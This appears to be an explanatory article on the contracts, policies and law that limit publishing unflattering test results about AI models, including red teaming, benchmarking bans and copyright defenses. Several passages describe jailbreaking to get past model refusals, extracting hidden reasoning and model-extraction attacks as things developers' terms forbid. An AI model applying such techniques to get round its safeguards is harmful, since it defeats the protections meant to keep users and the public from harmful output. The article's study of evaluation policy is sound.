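# Legal and norm barriers to publishing adverse findings about competitors' AI models

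## Who publishes unflattering results about AI models, and what can stand in the way?

An adverse finding about an AI model is a test result that reflects badly on it, such as a high rate of harmful answers or evidence that a claim by its maker is false. Many such findings come from outside the company that built the model, from university groups, nonprofit evaluators and competing developers. Competitors have the skill to test a model well and a commercial reason to hope for a bad result. Most of these outside testers need the company's permission to use the model and have to accept a contract to get it. That contract, the company's power to close an account, and the law on false statements and trade secrets all affect whether a sound finding is published.

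Testers depend most on the developer when a model is closed, meaning that it runs only on the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior after training. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), a group of 23 specialists in AI, security and law, observed that testers liked Meta's Llama 2 because they could run it on their own machines, without an account that anyone could cancel. Meta still kept a right to revoke the license.

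### How an outsider tests a closed model

The tester first opens an account with the developer, or with a cloud company that resells the model, and accepts the terms of service, the legal rules that bind every user. To ask more than a few dozen questions, the tester also needs an API key, a code that lets a program send requests and collect the answers automatically. The tester then chooses a set of prompts, such as exam problems, office tasks or requests for help with a crime. The tester can have the answers scored by people, by a program that checks them against an answer key, or by a second AI model. Finally, the tester sends the same prompts to other developers' models, because one model's score is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. Comparing several developers' models on the same tests is called cross-model evaluation.

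All of this is black-box testing, in which the tester sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its code or weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of the leading AI companies, contrasts this with white-box access, which adds the weights, the architecture and the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). Outsiders often get only black-box access.

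Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, paid $245.99 in measured usage fees to run 128 office tasks on eleven commercial AI systems. Even with staff time and infrastructure added, a small group can clearly afford to produce a comparison that embarrasses a very large company, but permission is harder to get than money.

Permission matters most in red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The term comes from computer security, where a red team has authorization to attack the system. AI researchers use it more loosely, and Longpre and colleagues define the testers as third parties with or without the developer's explicit consent. A developer has good reason to block a would-be bomber who requests bomb-making instructions, but the same request from a graduate student testing the model looks much the same in the developer's logs.

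### Access, testing and publication

A barrier can arise when an evaluator seeks access to a model, runs the test, or tries to publish the result, and an evaluator who is free at one stage may be blocked at the next. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the computing provider. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat tests in practice and have the means to continue over time. An evaluator may meet only some of these conditions, for example if it is free to publish but could soon lose access, or if it has ample resources but a contract that restricts what it can say.

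Developers have the most control over access. Anyone can read a public post on a social network, but, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) points out, people need accounts to see what a generative AI system produces, and the company decides who gets one. Developers have even more control over deeper access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public gets to see. In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that teams which designed their own tests, but did not control the computing and model access behind them, reached partial independence at most. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which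 includes freedom from the supplier. Even so, nearly everyone who tests a closed model is in the same position as those teams.

Trouble during a test usually starts with the usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. Breaching it also breaches the terms of service, and the developer can respond by closing the account or suing. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check those cases. The one case they describe is that of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, whose work documented what they call a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation, and he lost hundreds of dollars in fees. The company also blocked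 credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account. A developer can also slow a test without ending it by capping the number of requests an account may send. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, lists such caps among the technical obstacles to safety evaluation.

A tester who gets past these obstacles may still be unable to publish the full result. Stenstrom and colleagues reviewed the public terms of the companies whose services they had used and found that one company's terms expressly prohibit benchmarking. They published the score but withheld the company's name, calling it "Provider P". They say this is the only row in their results that no third party could reproduce, even in principle.

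Some barriers work without anyone enforcing them. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful research or speech for fear of legal or commercial consequences. A group that expects a fight over publication may never even open the account it needs to test a model. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, describe an implicit pressure on researchers who depend on industry resources to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. This pressure is hard to measure because it can exist without anyone making a threat.

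The barriers themselves fall under five headings.

| Barrier | How it works | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer claims that the tester broke terms the tester had accepted | At all stages |
| Loss of access | The developer suspends the account or turns down the next request for early access | During the test, or after publication |
| Suit over the statement | The developer sues for defamation (harm to its reputation), product disparagement (a false statement about a product that causes financial loss) or false advertising | After publication |
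| Secrecy duties | A confidentiality agreement or trade-secret law keeps evidence out of the published account | Before publication |
| Norms | Colleagues and competitors expect advance notice, restraint or silence, and a publisher who ignores them loses goodwill | Mostly before publication |

The norms are the least settled of these. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether and when to warn a company before publishing, and about whether to release the prompts that produced the bad behavior. Some shared their results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research, so it leaves out people whom the risks had deterred entirely.

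### Independent researchers, rivals and contracted evaluators

Independent researchers work alone or at a university, nonprofit or newspaper, and have no agreement with the developer beyond the terms every customer accepts. No one at the developer approves their text. Their main risk is losing their accounts over a provocative study, since they often need the same accounts for other projects. Developers run programs that give selected researchers extra access, but Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an applicant get in.

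A rival developer has money and lawyers, and it can run the same tests on its own model. But it may face a no-competition clause, which forbids using a service or its outputs to build a competing product, and a court may treat its published comparison as advertising. Readers will reasonably discount its claims, and the company it criticizes can test the rival's models in return. Rivals sometimes publish by agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 after testing each other's models (covered by VentureBeat).

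Companies other than the big laboratories can have the same conflict of interest. Stenstrom and colleagues all work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and competes with some of the firms whose products they scored. They left their own products out of the comparison, but conceded that this does not remove the conflict, because they had developed the test against those products. They did not notify the tested companies or give them a chance to reply before publication.

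The contracted evaluator works under an individual agreement with the developer. The agreement gives access that the other two don't have, to unreleased models, internal documents, and sometimes the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In return, the developer gets some say over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such arrangement, in which evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offered to pay the evaluators, but never on condition of a particular result. The right to approve publications for accuracy gives a developer considerable power, because the two sides often dispute whether an adverse finding is accurate.

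Newer agreements give the evaluator more freedom. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms. The nonprofit research lab takes no payment and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI may ask it to redact non-public information, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

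That last right has already been useful elsewhere. A team at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access" to Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely stated their highest-level conclusions about risk. They also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they cannot weigh that evidence themselves.

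The same organization can have more than one of these roles, depending on how it obtained each piece of evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR also used its own tests of publicly available models.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a university group tests how often Developer B's model helps with harmful requests. The group writes 1,000 such requests and sends them through an ordinary paid account, and the model complies with 180. A rival lab's model complies with 60 of the same requests. The rival lab separately runs the same test on both models and gets the same counts. Both the university group and the rival lab want to publish the sentence "Developer B's model complies three times as often".

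For a share *p* of *n* requests, the usual 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *n* = 1,000, that gives about 15.6 to 20.4% for Developer B's model (*p* = 0.18) and about 4.5 to 7.5% for the rival's (*p* = 0.06). The ranges are far apart, so luck in the choice of requests is a very poor explanation for the gap. "Three times" is less precise than it sounds, because the same kind of calculation gives a range of roughly 2.3 to 4.0 for the ratio. Both calculations treat the 1,000 requests as a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, which a hand-written set rarely is.

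The intervals also don't account for scoring mistakes. If the grader wrongly marked 3% of each model's refusals as compliance, the true counts would be about 155 and 31, and the accurate headline would be "five times as often".

Read strictly, the sentence means that Developer B's model complied with three times as many of these requests as the other model, under this scoring rule and on the date of the test. It does not mean that Developer B's model is three times as dangerous, since some of the 180 answers may be useless to a criminal or easy to find in a library. Nor does it mean that an ordinary customer has an 18% chance of seeing something harmful, or that Developer B was careless or lied. A gentler way to report the same counts is that Developer B's model refused 82% of the requests and the other model refused 94%.

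The sentence also leaves out which version of the model the testers used and how they accessed it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should hold only for the version and conditions tested, and that someone should review it when the developer updates the model. How testers access a model can matter as much as the version. When Stenstrom and colleagues ran one open-weight model through two hosting companies, it scored 26.12 out of 100 on one and 62.25 on the other. They later found that the host with the lower score rejected requests with more than four images, while some of their tasks needed thirteen. If they had reported the lower score with only the model's name, readers would have blamed the model.

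Published by the university group, the sentence is a research result with some missing qualifications, but the rival lab would also be claiming that its own product is better. The lab knows which kinds of request its model refuses reliably, and by choosing the 1,000 requests from those kinds it could produce an impressive ratio without miscounting any answers.

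## What do the terms of service forbid?

Before the university group or the rival lab publishes its sentence about Developer B's model, it needs to check the terms it accepted when it opened its account. These usually span more than one document. The main agreement covers payment and liability, lists restrictions, and binds the customer to a separate usage policy. Most developers have one agreement for people who use a chat app and another for businesses and anyone with an API key. A group that sends 1,000 requests by program will normally fall under the business version, even if it consists of three doctoral students paying by credit card.

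*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a study of AI providers' terms, notes that users tend not to read terms and probably miss updates. This is risky for testers. SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok), Anthropic and OpenAI all introduced new versions of their terms between late October and late November 2026, so a test that complied in the spring may breach the terms if repeated in the winter. Whether a court would enforce any of these clauses is a separate question.

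### Bans on publishing results

The most direct restriction is a ban on publishing benchmarks or performance results. Luma AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on May 14, forbid users of its video and image generators to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), dated January 15, use nearly the same wording for its coding agents, but say "publicly publish".

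Both clauses apply regardless of whether the results are true or flattering. If Developer B used either clause, the university group and the rival lab would breach it by publishing "three times as often", or even the gentler version, in which the model refused 82% of the requests. Under Cognition's text, they could still run the test and discuss the numbers among themselves. Luma's text is stricter, because the same list forbids "any security or vulnerability test" and any use of the service through a software tool, which, read literally, includes a web browser. Luma can waive these restrictions in an individual order, and it refers API and enterprise customers to separate terms.

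A confidentiality clause can have much the same effect. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the business terms of October 27, make "performance information relating to the Services" the company's confidential information, even if nobody has marked it confidential. Customers may share it only with staff, advisers and others who need it and accept the same duty of confidentiality, which generally lasts for five years after the contract ends. The prompts and answers count as the customer's own confidential information. So the university group could apparently publish all 180 harmful answers but not state how many there were. The group might argue that SpaceXSI never "disclosed" a figure that the group counted itself, or that a rate of harmful answers measures safety, not performance. These arguments are reasonable, but a university's lawyers may not want to rely on them.

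Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* let customers use the products for evaluation and testing but forbid them to "disclose Generated Output to a third party" without Google's written permission. Read narrowly, this restriction would let a tester publish a score but not the answers readers would need to check it. Google exempts a list of models, including Gemini 3 Flash, when customers use them on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

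Publicity clauses restrict how customers use a provider's name. SpaceXSI forbids customers to use its "name, logos, or marks" without written approval. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 1, 2025 forbids customers to put OpenAI's name on their "websites, media, or marketing materials" without permission. Taken literally, these clauses would stop a customer from naming the model it had tested. They are probably meant to stop companies from advertising a business relationship, which a research paper does not do. A rival lab that put its comparison on a product page would have a weaker argument that the clauses don't apply.

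### Bans on benchmarking

Some terms forbid the test itself. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models for paying customers, bans use of its service "for benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service" in its terms of July 10, 2026. The clause is quoted in ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Restrictions*, a page on a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The university group and the rival lab would both breach it by running their requests, even if they never published anything. The word "competitive" applies only to "analysis", so the clause covers benchmarking for any purpose. An automatically generated summary on the same page describes the ban more narrowly, as covering benchmarks "for competitive purposes", which would exempt the university group.

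A tester can avoid the ban by downloading an open-weight model and running it elsewhere. This answers questions about the model, but not whether a customer's host runs it properly. Stenstrom and colleagues found that the same model can score very differently on two hosts.

It is hard to tell how common such bans are. ConductAtlas labels the Fireworks clause "common", but its count of 250 out of 343 platforms includes acceptable-use restrictions of every kind. Neither OpenAI's Services Agreement nor a November 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bans benchmarking or publishing benchmarks.

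The Fireworks clause ends by forbidding any use "otherwise to our detriment or disadvantage", and other companies have similar catch-all wording. Luma AI forbids use "detrimental to Luma's business". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since October 8, 2025, forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Nearly every adverse finding harms someone's reputation a little, so these phrases could cover publishing one, even though they don't mention publication. Anthropic's wording applies to individuals using the chat app, but its commercial terms for API customers don't include it.

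### No-competition clauses

No-competition clauses are a much bigger concern for the rival lab than for the university group. Their wording varies a good deal between developers, and OpenAI has a second version of its clause in its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20. The table quotes an April 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, but ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a summary from May 2026, still lists a ban on developing competing models.

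| Document | What the customer may not do | How wide it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial terms (November 2026 copy) | Use the service "to build a competing product or service", or help someone else do so | Any competing product, even one that contains no Claude outputs |
| OpenAI, Services Agreement (May 2025) | Use outputs to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Competing models only, with a "Permitted Exception" |
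| OpenAI, usage policies (November 2026) | Use models or outputs to produce training material for "alternatives to or substitutes for" its models or services | Training data, and also scores, rankings and scoring rubrics used in training |
| Google, Gemini API terms (April 2025 copy) | Use the service to "develop models that compete with the Services" | Competing models only |
| SpaceXSI, business terms (October 2026) | Use outputs to train any AI system | All training, competing or not, unless an order form permits it |

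Anthropic's clause covers the widest range of products and SpaceXSI's the widest range of training. xAI's *Terms of Service*, an earlier version of the consumer terms for Grok, covered only "models or services that compete with xAI". Buying access through a cloud company doesn't avoid the restriction. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's clause for customers who use Claude through Amazon.

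None of these clauses forbids a competitor from running a test and publishing the result. The rival lab doesn't build anything when it sends 1,000 requests to Developer B's model and counts the answers. OpenAI expressly permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", which is the clearest support for cross-model evaluation in any of these documents.

The lab runs into difficulty when it wants to learn from the test. Developer B's model refused 820 of the requests, and the lab's engineers might like to train their own model on those refusals. Every clause in the table would forbid that if the lab's model competes with Developer B's. OpenAI's policy also forbids using its models' outputs to select training data, and it covers outputs from an evaluation that someone later uses for training. A lab that tests an OpenAI model can therefore publish the comparison but has to keep the answers away from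 its training team. How Anthropic's clause applies depends on why the lab used the service. A lab that runs the comparison to decide what to build next would find its use harder to justify than one that only wants to publish.

OpenAI's Permitted Exception matters mostly for the tools used in testing. It allows customers to use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services. It also allows them to develop models that mainly classify or organize data, provided they don't distribute those models or offer them commercially. Suppose the university group trains a small grader on OpenAI outputs to sort answers into "complied" and "refused". If the grader competes with OpenAI's products at all, the group may use it but may not release it with the paper, which will make the scoring harder for other researchers to repeat.

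For the university group, the rules on training can matter more than the rules on competition. A group that wants to train an open model on Grok's outputs needs permission from SpaceXSI even if the model will never be used commercially. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also requires authorization to train an AI model on outputs. Luma AI forbids using its outputs to "create, test, train, or otherwise develop" any AI model, which would stop a university from testing its deepfake detector on Luma's videos.

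### Bans on getting around safeguards

The university group's requests are a problem even if the group never trains anything. The current version of Anthropic's usage policy, in effect since November 12, 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, forbids bypassing a product's guardrails "without prior authorization" and gives "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as one example. The policy mentions jailbreaking, which means using tricks of wording to get past a model's refusals, but a plain request for bomb-making instructions also fits that example. If Developer B used this text, the group would arguably be in breach from its first request. The group could reply that a refused request bypasses nothing, but that would not help with the 180 requests that succeeded.

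Anthropic's policy exempts some security research from its rules against breaking into computers. The exemption covers systems that the researcher owns or has the owner's authorization to test, and work within an authorized bug bounty program (which pays outsiders to report flaws) or vulnerability disclosure policy. Because Claude belongs to Anthropic, researchers still need Anthropic's authorization to test Claude's safeguards. Anthropic also runs programs that let people working in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards.

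OpenAI's November policy is more explicit. Its list of forbidden uses includes "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", alongside terrorism and weapons development. The policy doesn't define how safety testing differs from the "model evaluation and benchmarking" it allows. A set of mathematics problems is clearly a benchmark and a set of 1,000 requests for help with crimes is clearly a safety test, but a test of how often a model invents medical facts could be either. OpenAI may grant exceptions to "specific partners", each limited to the approved partner, use and conditions. These exceptions can help a contracted evaluator but not a university group with an ordinary account. The ban on unsolicited testing is probably older than the November version, since OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does not list it among the changes.

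Neither company's policy has a general exemption for an independent researcher who tests its model's safeguards without asking first. SpaceXSI's Acceptable Use Policy similarly prohibits users from circumventing safeguards unless they belong to "an official Red Team" or have the company's written consent. These rules also apply to rival labs, though a large lab can offer something in return for permission, such as access to its own model.

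Several technical clauses can also catch a tester:

- **Reverse engineering.** OpenAI's Services Agreement defines this to include "model extraction or stealing attacks", in which someone sends enough queries to reconstruct part of a model, and any attempt to discover the service's underlying components. Counting harmful answers is a long way from that. A study that tries to recover a model's hidden instructions is closer.
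- **Hidden reasoning.** OpenAI forbids extracting "protected reasoning" by getting around safeguards. This limits outsiders who want to check whether a model's reasoning matches the answer it gives.
- **Automated access.** OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the consumer terms of January 1, forbid users to "automatically or programmatically" extract outputs. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid bots and scripts unless the user has an API key or other explicit permission. A researcher who wants to test the chat app that ordinary customers use may have to type 1,000 requests by hand.
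- **Shared access.** OpenAI requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. A nonprofit that wanted to offer researchers one account for many developers' models would need that approval.

Cross-model evaluation can also break the rules of a developer whose model is used only as a tool in the test. Anthropic forbids using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A tester who asks Claude to write jailbreaks for Developer B's model could lose access to both models.

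The most likely penalty is a closed account, and the developer doesn't have to prove a breach first. Anthropic may limit or suspend access if it suspects that a user has violated its policy. Under OpenAI's Services Agreement, neither side normally owes the other for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who breaches the agreement's restrictions, which include a ban on bypassing "safety mitigations", loses that protection. A separate cap limits total liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, which might be a few hundred dollars for a small research group. But the cap doesn't apply to willful misconduct, and a red teamer would struggle to argue that a jailbreak was accidental.

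### The reasons for these clauses

Developers seldom explain individual clauses. The fullest explanation in these documents concerns distillation, in which a company collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate them. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI objects that distillation can transfer capabilities "without carrying those safeguards over".

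That safety concern is real but doesn't fit the clause very well. A model trained on OpenAI's outputs can lack safeguards whether or not it competes with OpenAI, yet the policy covers only models intended as alternatives or substitutes. Protection from competitors explains that limit better. The rules at Anthropic and SpaceXSI that cover all training fit the safety argument more closely, but they also restrict harmless academic work.

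In either case the concern is about training, and nobody can train a model on a finding like "three times as often". But if the university group posted its full set of 1,000 answers online, a stranger who had never accepted the developer's terms could train on them. A thousand answers would be of little use for that, but a million might be valuable. Concern about distillation can therefore justify limits on releasing hidden reasoning or very large collections of outputs, but not on publishing test results.

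The stated purpose of the usage policies is to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to watch for dangerous requests and stop people who make them, but a much weaker reason to restrict what a tester publishes. A criminal learns very little from an 18% compliance rate, but could learn a lot from a working jailbreak or one of the 180 answers. The university group can leave those out, or withhold them until Developer B has fixed the problem. Leaving them out makes the finding harder to check, but readers still learn that the problem exists.

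The third reason is that bad benchmarks mislead customers. Luma, Cognition and Fireworks give no reasons in their clauses, but this is the most natural defense of a ban on publishing or benchmarking, and it has some merit. Stenstrom and colleagues' low score for an open-weight model turned out to reflect a host's limit on images, and a less careful group might have published it as a fact about the model.

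A ban is a poor remedy for mistaken test results, because it also silences the people who could correct them. If one group breaks the terms and publishes a wrong score for Developer B's model, a second group that repeats the test properly has to break the same terms to publish a correction. Developer B can publish its own figures, but readers have good reason to distrust those. The restriction is also one-sided, since Luma AI reserves the right to use data about its customers' activity for "benchmarking". A clause requiring testers to state the model version, the settings and the date would deal with most honest errors and still let testers publish their results.

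## Would a court enforce those terms?

If the university group publishes its "three times as often" finding despite a ban, Developer B can sue for breach of contract. In a US court, it would have to show that the group agreed to the terms, that publishing the finding broke one of them, and that the breach caused a loss. It could ask for money or for an injunction against publication. No court appears to have decided such a claim against someone who tested an AI model. The closest cases involve song lyrics, telephone listings and social media posts.

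### Agreement, breach and loss

Agreement is usually the easiest part to prove. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) explains that US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user must click to accept. A federal appeals court recently described "browsewrap" terms, which are posted on a website without requiring a click, as unenforceable. It placed sign-in pages that mention the terms near the button between the two. The university group opened an account to get its API key, so it very probably accepted the terms in a way a court would recognize.

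Someone who tests a model without an account is in a stronger position. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, which had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts, because Bright Data could reach the posts without logging in. A contract also binds only the people who accept it, so a newspaper that reprints the group's figures would not be in breach.

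Whether the group broke the terms depends on how the terms are worded. Courts tend to read ambiguous standard terms against the company that wrote them. This would help the group argue that a clause on "performance information" doesn't cover a safety test, but it wouldn't help much against a ban on publishing benchmarks, because 1,000 requests scored under a fixed rule are a benchmark on any ordinary reading.

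Loss is much harder to prove. Courts normally set damages to put the claimant where it would have been without the breach. Suppose a hospital reads the paper and cancels a contract on which Developer B would have made $80,000 in profit. Developer B would have to show that the hospital left because of the paper, not the price, and that the group could have foreseen such a loss. If it failed, it might still win a token sum. A liability cap like the one in OpenAI's Services Agreement could also keep the award very small, unless Developer B proved willful misconduct, which it could allege if the group had read the ban before publishing.

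An order to stay silent would help Developer B more, but US judges rarely grant one. They normally want proof that money could not repair the harm, and they are especially reluctant to stop publication in advance. In 2017 a Delaware court refused to stop a testing firm from publishing results on CrowdStrike's security software. Meeker (2024) writes in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* that even in contract law, courts rarely order specific performance, which requires a party to carry out its contractual promise.

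But free speech is not a complete defense for someone who promised to keep quiet. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a source from claiming damages from newspapers that broke a promise not to name him. The newspapers had made a specific promise to one person, which is quite different from accepting standard terms without reading them.

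### Copyright law as a defense

Henderson and Lemley argue that Developer B could lose even if it proved a breach. Software companies can often enforce a license through copyright, because a customer who exceeds the license is copying something the company owns. But Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI developers own what they are trying to control.

The first of these is the model's output. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produces without creative input from a human author. It compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. If anyone owns the output, it is more likely to be the user than the developer, and most developers' terms already assign the user whatever rights the developer has.

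Copyright probably doesn't protect the weights either. Training sets these billions of numbers automatically, without a person writing them. They are also functional, and copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation. The software that runs the model probably is protected, but a tester who sends questions through an API never copies it.

Developers therefore have to rely mainly on contract law, which in the United States is state law. Federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", some state claims. There are two routes:

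- **Express preemption.** Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, such as a right to control copying. Most courts ask whether the state claim requires an "extra element" that makes it different in kind.
- **Conflict preemption.** A state claim also fails if it stands in the way of what Congress meant copyright law to achieve.

Express preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. Otherwise a company could use a contract to regain control over facts and ideas that Congress had deliberately left free.

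In one case that supports Henderson and Lemley's argument, Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law displaced its contract claim. Henderson and Lemley consider the situation almost exactly the same as distillation.

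In the second case, X sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, found that X's claims conflicted with copyright law in three ways. X had only a non-exclusive license to its users' posts but wanted to stop everyone else from copying them. Its terms would have overridden fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission. They would also have given X control over material that no one can own, such as user names and likes.

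No-competition clauses are the least enforceable under this reasoning, because they restrict what people may do with outputs that the developer doesn't own. Agreements between direct competitors not to compete also often violate antitrust law, and California voids noncompete agreements as a matter of public policy. The authors also accuse developers of some hypocrisy, since developers defend training on other people's web pages as fair use but forbid others to train on their models' answers.

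A court is more likely to enforce a rule against harmful use, such as asking a model for help with crimes, than a no-competition clause, because the rule concerns safety and not control over copying. This is a problem for the university group, because a safety test breaks that rule.

A ban on publishing test results fits neither category well. The number 180 is a fact that the group counted for itself, and publishing it doesn't copy anything of Developer B's. Developer B could argue that a promise not to publish is therefore quite different from copyright. The group could answer that copyright law leaves facts free for everyone to use, and that standard terms imposed on the public should not take that freedom away. The group's argument seems better as policy, but an appeals court would have to extend the existing cases to accept it.

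### Courts that do enforce standard terms

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that many US courts would reject the copyright defense. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a license that barred commercial use of a database of telephone listings. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because a contract binds only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another federal appeals court enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering.

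Henderson and Lemley cite a 2017 survey by the law professor Guy Rub, which found that five of the federal appeals circuits seemed to follow the *ProCD* approach. One was the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. Henderson and Lemley now list that circuit as "perhaps" on the other side. Developer B's chances would therefore depend partly on where it sued.

Alsup's decision in the X case is also an unreliable basis for a defense, because other judges don't have to follow it. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) describes it as arguably a significant departure from many years of case law. The law firm adds that X might have won if it had owned the posts. That wouldn't help most AI developers, because they assign their rights in outputs to the customer. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis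 site, questions why copyright law should displace claims over things outside its scope, such as user names. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, Rub welcomed the decision and noted that Alsup's approach avoided many Ninth Circuit rulings against express preemption in contract cases.

Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. If the rival lab's lawyers negotiated an enterprise agreement with Developer B, a judge would have less reason to excuse the lab from a clause it had accepted. The university group is the more sympathetic defendant because it could only accept the terms or go without.

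Claims that rely on contract alone can reach the courts. Meeker describes how the nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy sued the television maker Vizio to obtain source code under an open-source license. Vizio tried to move the case to federal court on copyright grounds and failed. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) covers a dispute closer to AI, in which Fastcase, a supplier of legal data, accused the AI company Alexi of using licensed data to build a competing research product. Alexi reportedly denied any breach. These cases suggest that a judge might not immediately dismiss a developer's claim against a tester, though they don't show that the developer would win.

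### Have developers gone to court?

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no model developer had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its terms. This still appears to be true of breach-of-contract suits in early December 2026. The nearest exception is Microsoft's December 2024 suit against people who used stolen customer keys to get around the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft relied on anti-hacking law and other statutes, and using stolen keys is very different from testing a model through one's own account.

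Developers have had occasions to sue. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had violated its terms by generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of similar conduct (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). US developers also took their complaints to the authorities (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

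Chinese companies are difficult to sue in the United States, which may explain some of this restraint. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers also hold back because losing a suit would weaken their terms against everyone, while winning would strengthen the legal position of websites whose own terms forbid AI companies to collect their data.

This record is only limited reassurance for testers, because the accusations all concern training rather than publication, and a university in California is much easier to sue than a laboratory in Beijing.

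### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

The US *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* (15 U.S.C. § 45b) gives some testers a simpler defense than copyright. It voids clauses in form contracts that stop customers from reviewing what they buy. A "form contract" has standardized terms that a seller uses in selling or leasing goods or services and imposes on an individual without a meaningful chance to negotiate. The Act excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors.

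The law protects a review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of a seller's goods, services or conduct. A test of how often a model complies with harmful requests easily fits that description. A contract clause is void from the start if it prohibits or restricts such an assessment, imposes a penalty or fee for one, or makes the reviewer hand over the rights to it (a non-exclusive license is allowed). Offering a contract with such a clause is also unlawful, even if the seller never enforces it.

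The Act has several limits that matter to a tester:

- Sellers can still sue for defamation, and duties of confidentiality that the law itself imposes remain in force.
- A contract may still forbid the disclosure of trade secrets and of confidential commercial information "obtained from a person".
- A contract may forbid publishing unlawful material, or material that is "clearly false or misleading".
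- It may also forbid publishing viruses and other potentially damaging code. If some of the 180 harmful answers contained working malware, Developer B could still prohibit the group from posting them.

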